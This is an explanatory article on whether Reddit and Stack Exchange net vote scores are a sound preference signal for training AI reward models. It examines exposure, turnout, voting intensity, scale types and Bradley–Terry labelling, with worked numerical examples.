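# What a net upvote score measures as a preference signal

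## Votes, net scores and reward models

A net upvote score, or net score, is an item's upvotes minus its downvotes. Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, shows net scores on posts and comments. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose best-known member is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, does too. On both Reddit and Stack Exchange, the scores help determine what readers see first.

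AI developers also use net scores to train reward models. They take two answers to the same question, label the one with the higher net score "preferred", and train a model on many such pairs to predict which of two texts carries the label. This reward model then helps steer what a chatbot writes. The method assumes that people prefer the item with the higher score. They probably often do, but a vote total depends on a website's rules as well as its users' opinions, and the rules differ from site to site.

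### Voting on Reddit

Anyone with a Reddit account can vote a post or comment up or down. Each user gets one vote per item and can change it later. *What Is Reddit?*, an introductory guide to the site, calculates the score as upvotes minus downvotes, so a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), a study of voting on the site, defines the score the same way. Every post and comment starts with one upvote, according to Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), the draft prospectus for the company's stock market listing. A comment that no other user has voted on therefore has a score of 1. The starting vote does not change the order of items because every item gets one.

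Voting is anonymous, but the net total is usually public. A reader who sees a score of 8 cannot tell who voted or whether the votes split 12 to 4 or 8 to 0. "Public" now needs a qualification, because Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reported in October that Reddit was moving to a logged-in experience, with its homepage still open to visitors who have not logged in.

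The score then affects the order in which items are displayed. In Reddit's older open-source code, the "hot" order combines the logarithm of a post's net score with its age. According to mitodl's *Sorting*, a page of developers' notes on that code, an older item needs ten times the net score to make up for 12.5 hours of age. For example, a post from 8:00 a.m. with a score of 100 ranks level with a post from 8:30 p.m. that day with a score of 10. Reddit's current formula is less certain. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of the trending feed r/popular, describes the "hot" score as likely based on recency, the rate of comments and the upvote score. According to *What Is Reddit?*, comments under a post are sorted by score by default, with the highest at the top, though readers can choose another order.

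Votes are one of several inputs that affect which posts Reddit shows to users. In the prospectus, Reddit described using AI to recommend posts based on search queries, post topics and the behaviour of similar users. In October 2026 the company began to split its home feed into a "Following" tab, which shows only communities that the user has joined, and a "For You" tab, which mixes those with personalised recommendations (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*). Even so, a post with a good score tends to reach more readers, who can then vote on it, so its score partly reflects how many people saw it.

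### Voting on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange restricts voting more tightly. Its users unlock privileges by earning reputation, a points total that grows mainly when other people upvote what they write. On Stack Overflow, a user has traditionally needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote. Stack Overflow (2025) has since introduced "free votes" for newcomers below those thresholds, partly to teach them how voting works and partly to encourage them to return. The thresholds vary a little across the network. On Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network itself, a downvote requires 100 points.

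Stack Overflow also penalizes users for downvoting answers. The voter loses 1 point of reputation, while the person who posted a downvoted question or answer loses 2. Reddit doesn't penalize voters for downvoting. In *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), a blog post about whether to copy a newer ranking method from Reddit, Stack Overflow guessed that this made downvotes much rarer on its own site, but gave no figures. A mildly bad answer on Stack Overflow may escape downvotes that it would have received on Reddit, because some readers would rather keep their point.

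The same post explains why the company kept the plain net score. Its author worried that users would be confused to see a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, and wrote, "Score has its problems, but it is immediately understandable". Being easy to understand is a good reason for a website to use the score, but it has no bearing on whether the score measures preference.

Officially, an upvote on Stack Overflow marks a post as interesting, well-researched and useful, and a downvote marks it as wrong, poorly researched or badly explained. These are judgments of quality, which a person can make about an answer without personally liking or needing it. But the company has also encouraged other motives for voting. *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010), a Stack Overflow blog post urging more people to vote, announced a badge for casting the daily maximum of 30 votes and another for upvoting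 rival answers to a question the voter had also answered. The post ended by quoting Samuel Adams that a citizen's vote is no "present or a compliment", yet Stack Overflow's help page about voting recommends the upvote as a great way to thank an author for time and effort. A net score gives each vote the same weight, whether it was cast to judge quality, thank an author or earn a badge.

### Reward models and the cost of preference data

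A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers train it to give higher numbers to preferred responses. They usually start with a language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs this number instead of predicting the next word.

They use that number in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from straying too far from its original behavior. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the chatbot. The chatbot generates N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

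Developers do this because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can say which of two answers is better, however, and Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that this is far easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Developers usually hire people to make these judgments, which Lambert says costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. He considers a contract of roughly $500,000 small. Such a contract might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches because of poor quality. Many teams new to the field skip human data and use judgments from other AI models.

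Forum votes look cheap by comparison. Millions of people have already cast them, on subjects from linear algebra to divorce, and no developer had to recruit or train the voters. The data may still cost money, as Reddit told investors in 2024 that data licensing was one of its lines of business. Votes can also supply much more data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Alibaba's Qwen team, assembled about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange votes, while the largest human preference dataset it later used for fine-tuning held 800,000.

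### From scores to preference pairs

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. Hired annotators produce the label by reading both responses and choosing. To build a pair from a forum, Wang and colleagues treat the question as the prompt, randomly draw two of its answers with different net votes, and label the one with more net votes as preferred.

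Suppose a question has three answers, with net scores of 41, 12 and 11. The answer at 41 is labeled "preferred" over each of the others, and the answer at 12 is labeled "preferred" over the answer at 11. Each label records only which score was higher, although a developer can drop pairs whose scores are too close.

To train on these pairs developers need a rule that connects the model's numbers to the labels. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the number r_A and response B the number r_B, then

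P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5.

Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label. If the label in the example favours A, the loss is about 0.31, and a small adjustment widens the gap between the two rewards. If the label favours B, the loss is about 1.31, and a larger adjustment narrows the gap. The purpose of training is to produce a model that, after enough pairs, can score texts that were not in the training data.

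Even when a paid annotator labels an answer "preferred", the label means only that the annotator judged it better than the alternative shown. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, and that both answers in a pair may be wrong. With forum votes, it's possible that nobody compared the two answers at all. A forum user votes on one answer, perhaps without reading the other and possibly before the other was posted, and the developer infers a preference from the two vote totals.

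### Three meanings of "preference"

The inference might still be sound, depending on what it is supposed to recover, because "preference" has at least three meanings in this setting.

"Preference" can mean which of two items one person would choose with both in view. It can also mean the pairwise majority, where A beats B if more people prefer A to B than prefer B to A. Or it can mean how much an item benefits people on average, which depends on how large the benefits are as well as on who gets them.

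The answer that wins a majority vote can easily differ from the one that saves the most time on average. Suppose ten programmers get the same error message and find two answers to it. For the six with a common setup, answer A saves 30 minutes and answer B saves 25. For the four with an older setup, A does nothing and B saves an hour. If each votes for the answer that saves them more time, A wins six to four, but B saves an average of 39 minutes against 18 for A.

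The Bradley–Terry probability of 0.73 could mean that one wavering person would pick A 73 times out of 100, or that 73 people out of 100 would pick A every time. The formula is consistent with both. On the second reading, the ten programmers give A a probability of 0.6, which does not reflect the hour that B saves the other four.

Some scholars doubt that there is a definite quantity to recover. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace RLHF to a series of assumptions that its users seldom state, including that human preferences exist and can all be quantified and measured. They cite a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's. They also cite behavioural economists who say a "preference" may be a convenient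 stand-in for habits, duties and perceived norms. Lambert and colleagues treat a reward model as a target for optimisation, without claiming that it accurately represents human values. That seems the right default for a model trained on votes, though it leaves open how inaccurate the representation is. The ten programmers have definite preferences, and the problem in that example comes from adding them up.

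Any number attached to items ranks them consistently. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so preference labels taken from the net scores under one question can never form a cycle. Some set of rewards, such as the net scores themselves, will always agree with every label, and in that sense a reward model can always fit them. But the same is true of numbers unrelated to anyone's opinion. If a developer counted the vowels in each answer and labeled the answer with more vowels "preferred", the labels would be just as consistent. A reward model would probably learn them well, too, because longer answers tend to have more vowels and the model can pick up length from the text. It would have more trouble with a number that leaves no trace in the text, such as the minute the answer was posted, but those labels would be no less consistent.

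A good fit does not show whether the ranking is anyone's preference. A ranking by net score might agree with what a given reader would choose, with what most readers would choose, or with what would help readers most on average, but it cannot always agree with all three. Most of the ten programmers would choose the less useful answer, so no ranking can put both the majority's choice and the more useful answer first.

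## How exposure, turnout and intensity enter the score

All ten programmers in that example read both answers and voted. On a forum, most users never see a given post, and most who see it don't vote. Its net score therefore comes from a minority of users.

Three quantities determine the score. Exposure is the number of people who saw the item and could have voted on it. Turnout is the share of those people who voted, up or down. Approval share is the share of their votes that were upvotes. Together they give

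expected net score = exposure × turnout × (2 × approval share − 1)

Exposure times turnout is the number of votes. If the approval share is a, upvotes make up a fraction a of the votes and downvotes a fraction 1 − a, so the difference is 2a − 1. This factor is 1 when every vote is an upvote, 0 when the votes split evenly and −1 when every vote is a downvote. Chance affects who votes, so the formula gives an expected score, which is the average over many imaginary repeats with the same kind of audience. The formula leaves out the extra point that Reddit gives every author.

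Researchers have modelled votes on news sites in much the same way. *Social Information Processing in Social News Aggregation*, a study of the link-sharing site Digg, multiplies a story's visibility by its "interestingness", the probability that someone who has seen the story will vote for it. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) adds downvotes. It models the growth of a Reddit post's score over ten minutes as the expected number of votes times the difference between the fractions of upvotes and downvotes. The expected number of votes depends on the post's position on the page, its age, its current score and its own appeal.

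### Two posts at +40

Suppose 20,000 people see Post A, 2% of them vote, and 55% of the votes are upvotes. That makes 220 upvotes and 180 downvotes, for a score of +40. Only 1,000 people see Post B, but 5% of them vote and 90% of the votes are upvotes. That makes 45 upvotes and 5 downvotes, which is also a score of +40, even though B's voters were much more favorable. If 20,000 people had seen B and voted at the same rates, B would have scored +800.

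If A's approval share rises to 60% and nothing else changes, A gets 240 upvotes and 160 downvotes and scores +80, twice B's score. If A and B were answers to the same question, a developer building preference pairs would label A "preferred", even though 40% of A's voters downvoted it, compared with 10% of B's.

A has the higher score partly because 240 people upvoted it and only 45 upvoted B, and +80 is the right answer if a site wants to know how much net approval A has collected in total. But A had twenty times the audience, and studies of position bias on live platforms have found that a site's own ranking can produce an audience gap like that. The size of their past audiences doesn't help a reader choose between the two posts.

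Chance also affects the original Post A's score more than B's. If viewers decide independently, the standard deviation of a net score (its typical distance from the average) is close to the square root of the number of votes. That is 20 points for A, with 400 votes, and about 7 for B, with 50. If the same audience saw both posts afresh, A could easily end at +20 or +60, whereas B would probably stay between +33 and +47.

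The three factors affect one another on a real site, although the formula treats them as separate. An early run of downvotes can reduce a post's exposure by pushing it out of sight. As a post's audience grows, the kind of people in it may also change. In Stoddard's example, an article in 50th place on r/news, Reddit's news forum, is probably seen only by visitors to that forum. If it climbs to first place, it may appear on Reddit's front page, where other people vote on it. B's +800 therefore depends on the assumption that the next 19,000 viewers would have had the same tastes as the first 1,000.

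When downvotes are very rare, the approval share has little effect on differences in net score. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, uses the net score to measure approval and the sum of upvotes and downvotes to measure engagement. Only 0.31% of the 13.5 million votes were downvotes, so the two measures were nearly identical. By both measures, a discussion ten times as large drew about six times as many votes. With an approval share of 99.7%, the last factor in the formula is 0.99, and differences between scores come almost entirely from exposure and turnout. People probably downvote more than these agents did, but the same arithmetic applies to any forum where downvotes are rare.

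### Who bothers to vote

Voters are not a random sample of viewers. Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018), in *GuessTheKarma*, note that people who care more about an item, for or against, are more inclined to rate it. Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, makes the same point about elections, where only voters with high stakes are likely to take part if voting carries a fixed burden. Clicking an arrow takes very little effort, but many readers evidently don't think it's worth the trouble.

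The simplest way to model this is with a threshold. Each viewer has a number between −1 (hates the post) and +1 (loves it), and we assume that people vote only if their number is at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

Suppose 100 people see both X and Y. Everyone mildly likes X, at +0.4, which is below the threshold for voting, so X scores 0. Ten people love Y, at +1, and upvote it. The other ninety mildly dislike Y, at −0.4, and don't vote, so Y scores +10. Y has the higher net score even though ninety of the 100 people prefer X and the average feeling is +0.4 for X and −0.26 for Y.

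Once a person has crossed the threshold, the score no longer reflects how strongly they feel. If Y's ten fans felt +0.6 instead of +1, the average would fall to −0.30 and the score would stay at +10. Near the threshold, a tiny change of feeling can change the score a lot. If the ninety disliked Y at −0.49, they would still not vote, but at −0.51 they would all downvote it and the score would drop from +10 to −80.

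The threshold also depends on the site. Say the ninety dislike Y at −0.6. Where downvoting has no penalty, Y scores −80. On Stack Overflow, the penalty for downvoting an answer might raise the threshold for a downvote to 0.7. Then none of the ninety votes and Y scores +10, even though people's opinions of Y are the same.

The net score is a much better preference signal under a less extreme assumption than a hard threshold. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) analyses a two-candidate election in which voting is voluntary and takes effort. People vote if the effort is less than the benefit, which is how much they care about the result multiplied by the chance that their vote decides it. If the effort required is uniformly distributed across people, then among supporters of the same candidate, someone who cares twice as much is twice as likely to vote. In one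 example, 90% of the population favours candidate A, but the other 10% feel at least nine times as strongly. In a large election, the 10% vote at a rate at least nine times as high, and B wins. If everyone had to vote, A would win regardless of how strongly people felt.

To apply the same idea to X and Y, suppose each viewer's chance of voting is a tenth of the strength of their feeling, so that a person at +0.4 has a 4% chance of voting and a person at +1 has a 10% chance. On average, X then gets 4 upvotes and no downvotes, for a score of +4. Y gets 1 upvote from its fans and 3.6 downvotes from everyone else, for a score of −2.6. The total feeling was +40 for X and −26 for Y, so each expected score is a tenth of the total. When turnout rises in proportion to intensity, the net score measures total liking among the people who saw the item, whereas a count of who likes and dislikes it would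 leave out how strongly they feel.

Forum voting probably doesn't work this way. Even for elections, Krishna and Morgan (2015) prove the result in the published version of their paper only under certain conditions on voters' values, voting costs and the size of the electorate, and they show that it can fail without those conditions. Voters in their model also turn out because they might decide the election. One more vote on a Reddit post with a score of 4,000 decides almost nothing, so the person casting it must have another motive, such as habit or gratitude, and there is no particular reason for such motives to grow in proportion to how much the person likes the post. Their model also assumes that the cost of voting doesn't depend on which side a person is on, whereas Stack Overflow imposes a cost only on downvoters.

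Ghodsi, Latifian and Seddighin (2020), in *On the Distortion Value of Elections with Abstention*, also found that abstention can improve results. They place voters and two candidates on a line and judge the winner by the total distance from all voters, where less is better. In a bad case for majority rule, 49% of voters are at the left candidate's position and 51% are just to the right of the midpoint. If everyone votes, the right candidate wins, although the 51% barely prefer that candidate, and the total distance is nearly three times what it would have been under the left candidate. In one version of the model, voters with weaker preferences are more likely to abstain, and each voter's chance of voting is the difference between their distances to the two candidates divided by the sum. The expected winner's total distance is then never more than 1.522 times the smallest possible.

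In that version, voters may abstain out of indifference, when the two candidates seem about equally good, or out of what Ghodsi and colleagues call alienation, when both are far away. A voter at distances 1 and 3 from the candidates votes half the time, while a voter at distances 11 and 13 votes only about 8% of the time, even though the gap is still 2. A forum reader who doesn't vote may be indifferent or alienated, or may not have an account.

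Both papers are about elections, where each voter compares the two candidates, but forum users vote on each post separately. Ninety people rate X at +0.4 and Y at −0.4, a gap of 0.8, and the other ten rate Y 0.6 above X. If they had to choose between the two posts, with the same threshold of 0.5 applied to the gap, all 100 would vote and X would win 90 to 10. When they vote on each post separately, the ninety people's preference for X doesn't affect either score, because they don't feel strongly enough about either post to vote on it.

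### What the published numbers reveal

The formula has three unknowns, so a net score alone can't determine them. Any positive score is consistent with any turnout and any approval share above 50%, given the right exposure. A score of +40 fits Post A and Post B, but it also fits a post that 4,000 people saw, with 1% turnout and no downvotes. A positive score shows only that upvotes outnumbered downvotes.

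Reddit used to display upvote and downvote totals alongside the score, but it altered the totals to confuse spammers, a practice known as vote fuzzing. According to Reddit's *JSON*, an older guide for programmers, a post with 5 upvotes and 3 downvotes might appear with 23 and 21, or with 12 and 10. Both altered pairs give the correct score of 2, but they imply approval shares of 52% and 55%, when the real share was 62.5%.

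In June 2014 Reddit replaced the vote totals on posts with the percentage of people who liked the post, and removed the totals from comments. In The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site’s new voting system*, Reddit staff member Chad Birch explained that fake downvotes made very popular posts drift towards "55 percent like it", and that accurate totals would have exposed the site's defences against cheating. Users complained that a post with 1 upvote and a post with 20 would both show 100%.

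The percentage is more useful in combination with the score. Stoddard points out that the two together are enough to recover the upvote and downvote totals, because the number of votes equals the score divided by (2 × approval share − 1). A score of +40 means 400 votes at 55% and 50 votes at 90%. If the percentage is rounded to a whole number, the calculation is less precise when opinion is divided. "55%" could be anything from 54.5% to 55.5%, so the number of votes could be anything from 364 to 444, while for "90%" the range is only 49 to 51. At exactly 50%, the score is 0 and the number of votes could be anything. Glenski and colleagues, however, say it is impossible to learn a post's actual number of upvotes through Reddit's API, the interface programs use to request data.

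Programmers can get the score and the percentage for posts through PRAW, a Python library for Reddit's API. For comments, PRAW's *Comment* lists a score but no percentage, though the list may be incomplete. Reddit shows view counts to few people. Social Media Today reported that the person who wrote a post and the moderators of its forum can see its views once it has at least ten, and that the figures expire after 45 days. According to Engadget's *Reddit adds analytics and drafts for comments*, Reddit later added statistics, including view counts, to help users gauge the impact of their own comments.

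In Stack Overflow's API documentation, *Type question* lists upvotes, downvotes and views for every question. *Type answer* lists upvotes and downvotes but no views, and developers build preference pairs from answers. Answers to one question share a page, so the question's view count sets a rough upper limit on their exposure. But an answer posted two years after the question gets no exposure from earlier visits, and fewer people scroll down to the last answer on a long page.

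| Item | Net score | Upvotes and downvotes | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit post | Public | Estimated from the score and percentage | Author and moderators |
| Reddit comment | Public | Ratio in the author's statistics | In the author's statistics |
| Stack Overflow question | Public | Public | Public |
| Stack Overflow answer | Public | Public | Not listed |

With the upvote and downvote totals, a developer can calculate the approval share and the number of votes, which is enough to distinguish Post A from Post B. But the developer still can't separate exposure from turnout, because 50 votes could come from 1,000 viewers with 5% turnout or 10,000 viewers with 0.5% turnout. Stoddard writes that if an article received only 5 votes, "we don't know if 5 or 500 users viewed that article".

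A view count would settle this only if it counted the relevant kind of exposure. In *On reddit, roughly 500 views = 1 click*, Weinberg describes submitting an article to r/technology, where it got 175,000 views and just over 1,100 upvotes. That is about 0.6 upvotes per 100 views, well below the turnout of either invented post above. But Reddit counts a view each time the post appears in front of a user, and only 310 visits to the article came from Reddit, so there were more than three upvotes for every visit. Some voters may have read the article elsewhere, but most probably voted on the headline. Exposure therefore depends on whether "seeing the item" means seeing the headline, which at most 175,000 users did, or reading the article, which most voters probably did not do.

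Showing items in random order would help even without view counts, because all items would get about the same exposure and the ratio of two net scores would no longer depend on it. In MusicLab, an experiment with a music download site, one group of users saw songs in random order and without download counts. Stoddard approximates these conditions statistically by comparing how quickly articles collect votes at different positions on the page. He defines an article's quality as the score it would get if every article reached the same number of users and those users saw no scores or comment counts.

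Turnout is still part of quality under this definition. Suppose two posts each reach 1,000 people. On the first, 1% vote and every vote is an upvote, for a score of +10. On the second, 5% vote and 70% of the votes are upvotes, for a score of +20. The second post has twice the "quality" of the first, although 30% of its voters downvoted it. It may be more interesting, or it may just be about a subject on which people like to vote. A developer who also had the upvote and downvote totals could at least see that the posts differ in both turnout and approval share.

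None of these numbers measures what non-voters thought. Post B had 1,000 viewers, 45 upvotes and 5 downvotes, so 950 viewers left no opinion. The share of viewers who liked B could be anywhere from 4.5%, if all 950 disliked it, to 99.5%, if they all liked it. For the original Post A, the range is 1.1% to 99.1%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so even perfect records of views and votes cannot prove that a larger share of viewers liked B than liked A.

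To say more, the developer has to assume something about non-voters, usually that they resemble voters. This assumption may often be roughly right, but it fails badly for Y, which has an approval share of 100% although 90% of its viewers dislike it. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to predict how individual Reddit users would vote, including lurkers, who visit often but vote less. Because the model learns from votes, it can estimate how someone who rarely votes would vote, but it has much less evidence about someone who never does.

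The alternative is to ask people who did not choose to vote. Glenski and colleagues did this with a game that assigned players pairs of Reddit images and asked which they preferred. The majority chose the image with the higher Reddit score in only 68% of pairs.

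## What kind of scale a net score is

Glenski and colleagues tested only the order of the scores, but developers often use more than that. Some treat a lead of 50 as a clearer preference than a lead of 5, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a collection of Reddit comment pairs, lists the ratio of the two scores for each pair. Whether a net score can support these uses is a question for measurement theory, which studies what numbers represent when people assign them to things. The theory's main test is to rescale the numbers in every permitted way and see which statements about them remain true.

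### Scales and permitted changes

If yesterday's high was 100°F and today's is 110°F, today's number is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius, the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The ratio depends on the scale, but today is hotter on both. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) uses a similar example to define meaningfulness. A numerical statement is meaningful if no permitted rescaling changes whether it is true.

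A scale's type depends on which rescalings it permits. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens distinguished ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes also describe difference and absolute scales.

| Scale | Permitted change | Example | A statement that stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | A is higher than B |
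| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | Temperature in °F or °C | A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C |
| Difference | Add any number | Bradley–Terry scores | A leads B by 1 |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Weight | A is twice B |
| Absolute | None | A count of people | A is 7 |

In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes explain where these types come from. A theory of weight, for example, starts with observations of a balance, such as which of two objects sinks and what happens when two objects share a pan. The theorist first shows that numbers can represent these observations, with larger numbers for heavier objects and addition for objects placed together. The theorist then works out which choices of numbers would represent them equally well. For weight, only the choice of unit is free, so weight is on a ratio scale.

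A measurement of preference would be based on observations of people's choices between items. A developer who downloads net scores has not observed any such choices and can't determine the scale's type from the scores alone. Suppes and Zinnes point out that determining a scale's type requires knowing what its numbers represent.

Statisticians have long argued over how strictly to apply these scale types. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using them to guide the design of statistical software, and Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to "fruitful results". A developer who accepts these points can still apply a simpler test: if a claim about preference would become false merely because more people visited the page, the claim is partly about traffic.

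### Higher, ahead by 50, twice as high

A net score is an exact count of votes. Suppes and Zinnes put counting on an absolute scale and Stevens puts it on a ratio scale, but on either view "A has twice as many net votes as B" is a fact about the votes. Developers run into difficulty when they treat it as a fact about preference, because the same preferences would have produced different scores with a different audience.

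Suppose answers A and B in one thread have net scores of 100 and 50, on a site that adds no starting vote. With half as many visitors and nothing else changed, we would expect scores of 50 and 25. A would still have twice B's score, but its lead would fall from 50 to 25. Traffic therefore acts like a unit of measurement that differs between threads, so a lead of 50 in one thread can't be compared directly with a lead of 50 in another, just as 50 grams can't be equated with 50 kilograms. A developer who keeps only pairs with a lead of at least 50 will mostly keep pairs from busy threads.

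Reddit's starting vote distorts the ratios between scores, which would otherwise stay the same when a thread's traffic changes. If other users gave two comments 2 and 1 net votes, Reddit displays 3 and 2, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. With ten times the traffic, it would display 21 and 11, a ratio of 1.91, and with a hundred times the traffic, 201 and 101, a ratio of 1.99. A comment with one upvote from another user has twice the displayed score of a comment on which nobody else has voted. Stevens writes that a scale is not a ratio scale if a constant can be added to its values. Here the constant is known, so a developer can subtract 1 from every score before taking ratios.

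All of this assumes that extra visitors see every answer. If each answer has its own audience, even the order can change, as with the earlier post that scored +80 from 20,000 viewers and would have scored +4 from 1,000. Multiplying a score by a positive number can't change its sign, so when audiences differ by unknown amounts, only the sign can be compared. That is less than an ordinal scale provides. Answers on one Stack Overflow page are probably between these two cases, because they share many but not all of their visitors.

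### What Bradley–Terry scores require

Bradley–Terry scores differ from net scores in that only the gap between two rewards matters. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, people choose A over B 73% of the time, and doubling every reward would raise that to 88%. Saying that A leads by 1 is therefore meaningful, but saying that A has twice B's reward is not. When the answers in a thread share an audience, the ratio of their net scores is meaningful, but the difference is not.

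This is why net scores give absurd results when used as rewards. The earlier question had answers with scores of 41, 12 and 11. If these were Bradley–Terry scores, readers would choose the 12-point answer over the 11-point one 73% of the time, which is believable. But they would choose the 12-point answer over the 41-point one less than once in a trillion times.

Bradley–Terry scores also don't exist for every set of preferences. Write P(A over B) for the probability that a reader chooses A over B. Suppes and Zinnes show that if these probabilities are all strictly between 0 and 1, suitable scores exist exactly when every three items satisfy

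P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(B over A) · P(C over B) · P(A over C)

Dividing the left side by the right gives the odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, times the odds of C over A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over B are exp(r_A − r_B), so the product is exp(r_A − r_B + r_B − r_C + r_C − r_A). The rewards cancel, leaving exp(0), which is 1, so the two sides are equal.

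Suppose readers choose A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and A over C four-fifths of the time. The left side is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45, and the right side is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45, so the condition holds. The odds are 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, so rewards of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C reproduce all three probabilities.

If readers instead choose A over C only two-thirds of the time, the left side is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 and the right side is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. No scores can fit, because A must lead B by 0.69 and B must lead C by 0.69, but A must lead C by only 0.69.

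Ordinary readers could produce the second case if they split into three equal groups that rank the answers A-B-C, C-A-B and B-A-C. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so there is no cycle. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of their choices for each pair would get the order right, but it would give probabilities of about 61%, 61% and 72% instead of 67% for all three.

Net scores can't reveal this problem. If a developer converts any three positive numbers into pairwise probabilities by dividing each number by the sum of the pair, the probabilities will satisfy the condition whatever readers actually prefer.

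### Net scores as head-to-head votes

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, make almost exactly that conversion. They start from a reasonable complaint. In an SHP thread about reducing the sugar in recipes, four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary labels treat the comment at 15 as preferred to the comment at 14 just as firmly as they treat the comment at 101 as preferred to the comment at 9. VPO, short for vote-based preference optimization, replaces the all-or-nothing label with an estimated probability that the first response is better:

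(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the two responses, and c is a positive constant, which Cho and colleagues set to 1. The derivation treats every vote as an independent choice between the two responses. Adding c is like starting each response with c votes, so a few real votes can't produce an extreme estimate. With c = 1, scores of 101 and 9 give 102/112, or 0.91. Scores of 15 and 14 give 0.52, and 14 and 9 give 0.60.

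This would be a sensible estimate if v₁ and v₂ counted real head-to-head votes. For SHP, however, Cho and colleagues use Reddit's displayed scores, so the label is valid only if each point of a comment's net score stands for one reader who compared the two comments and chose that comment.

The comments at 14 and 9 have 13 and 8 net votes without their authors' own votes. Suppose nobody downvoted either. If 21 different people each upvoted their favorite, an estimate of about 0.6 is fair. But the displayed scores would be the same if eight people upvoted both comments and five others upvoted only the first. Then all five voters who distinguished between the comments favored the first, and the same formula would give 6/7, or about 0.86.

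Because downvotes cancel upvotes, a net score doesn't show how many people voted, yet the formula treats larger scores as stronger evidence. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.60, while 200 and 100 give 0.67. Negative scores can also make the formula give an impossible probability. Scores of 5 and −3, for example, would give 6/4, or 1.5, so a developer has to leave such comments out.

The formula is older than VPO. Suppes and Zinnes list it among several equivalent ways to write the Bradley–Terry model, but their constant can change with the unit of the scores. If traffic multiplied both scores by ten, a constant ten times as large would give the same probability. VPO instead keeps the constant, c, at 1. Reddit's starting vote has the same effect as raising c from 1 to 2, which Cho and colleagues presumably didn't intend.

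The experiments give VPO some support. Cho and colleagues applied it to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. With LLaMA 7B, on a general set of prompts, VPO won 55% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 33%. But a version that softened every label by the same amount, regardless of votes, won 52%, so most of the gain may have come from avoiding all-or-nothing labels. With Pythia 2.8B, VPO won 57%, well above uniform softening's 50% but barely above ordinary DPO's 56%, and the standard deviations were about 1.5 points. These win rates reflect GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, so they don't show that 60% of readers would choose the comment at 14 over the comment at 9.

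### Logarithmic labels

Other developers take the logarithm of the votes. For *WebGLM*, a question-answering system that searches the web, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) trained one of their comparison models to predict log₂(u + 1) directly, where u is an answer's number of upvotes, instead of training it on pairs of answers. The answers came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from Reddit.

Stevens allows logarithms only on ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes are more permissive, and think the answer depends on the whole statement in which the logarithm appears. In one of their examples, the equation y = log x + constant is meaningful if x is on a ratio scale and y is on a difference scale. Votes within a thread are roughly on a ratio scale when the answers share an audience, and Bradley–Terry scores are on a difference scale, so a logarithm is a natural way to convert votes to Bradley–Terry scores.

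In the earlier example, suppose the answers at 41 and 12 have no downvotes. Their labels are 5.39 and 3.70, a gap of 1.69. If the thread's traffic doubles, they have 82 and 24 upvotes. The raw lead doubles from 29 to 58, but the gap between the labels rises only to 1.73. Without the added 1, which is needed because zero has no logarithm, the gap would not change. The added 1 matters more at low counts. The labels for answers with 3 and 1 upvotes are 1 apart, but with ten times the traffic they would be 1.49 apart.

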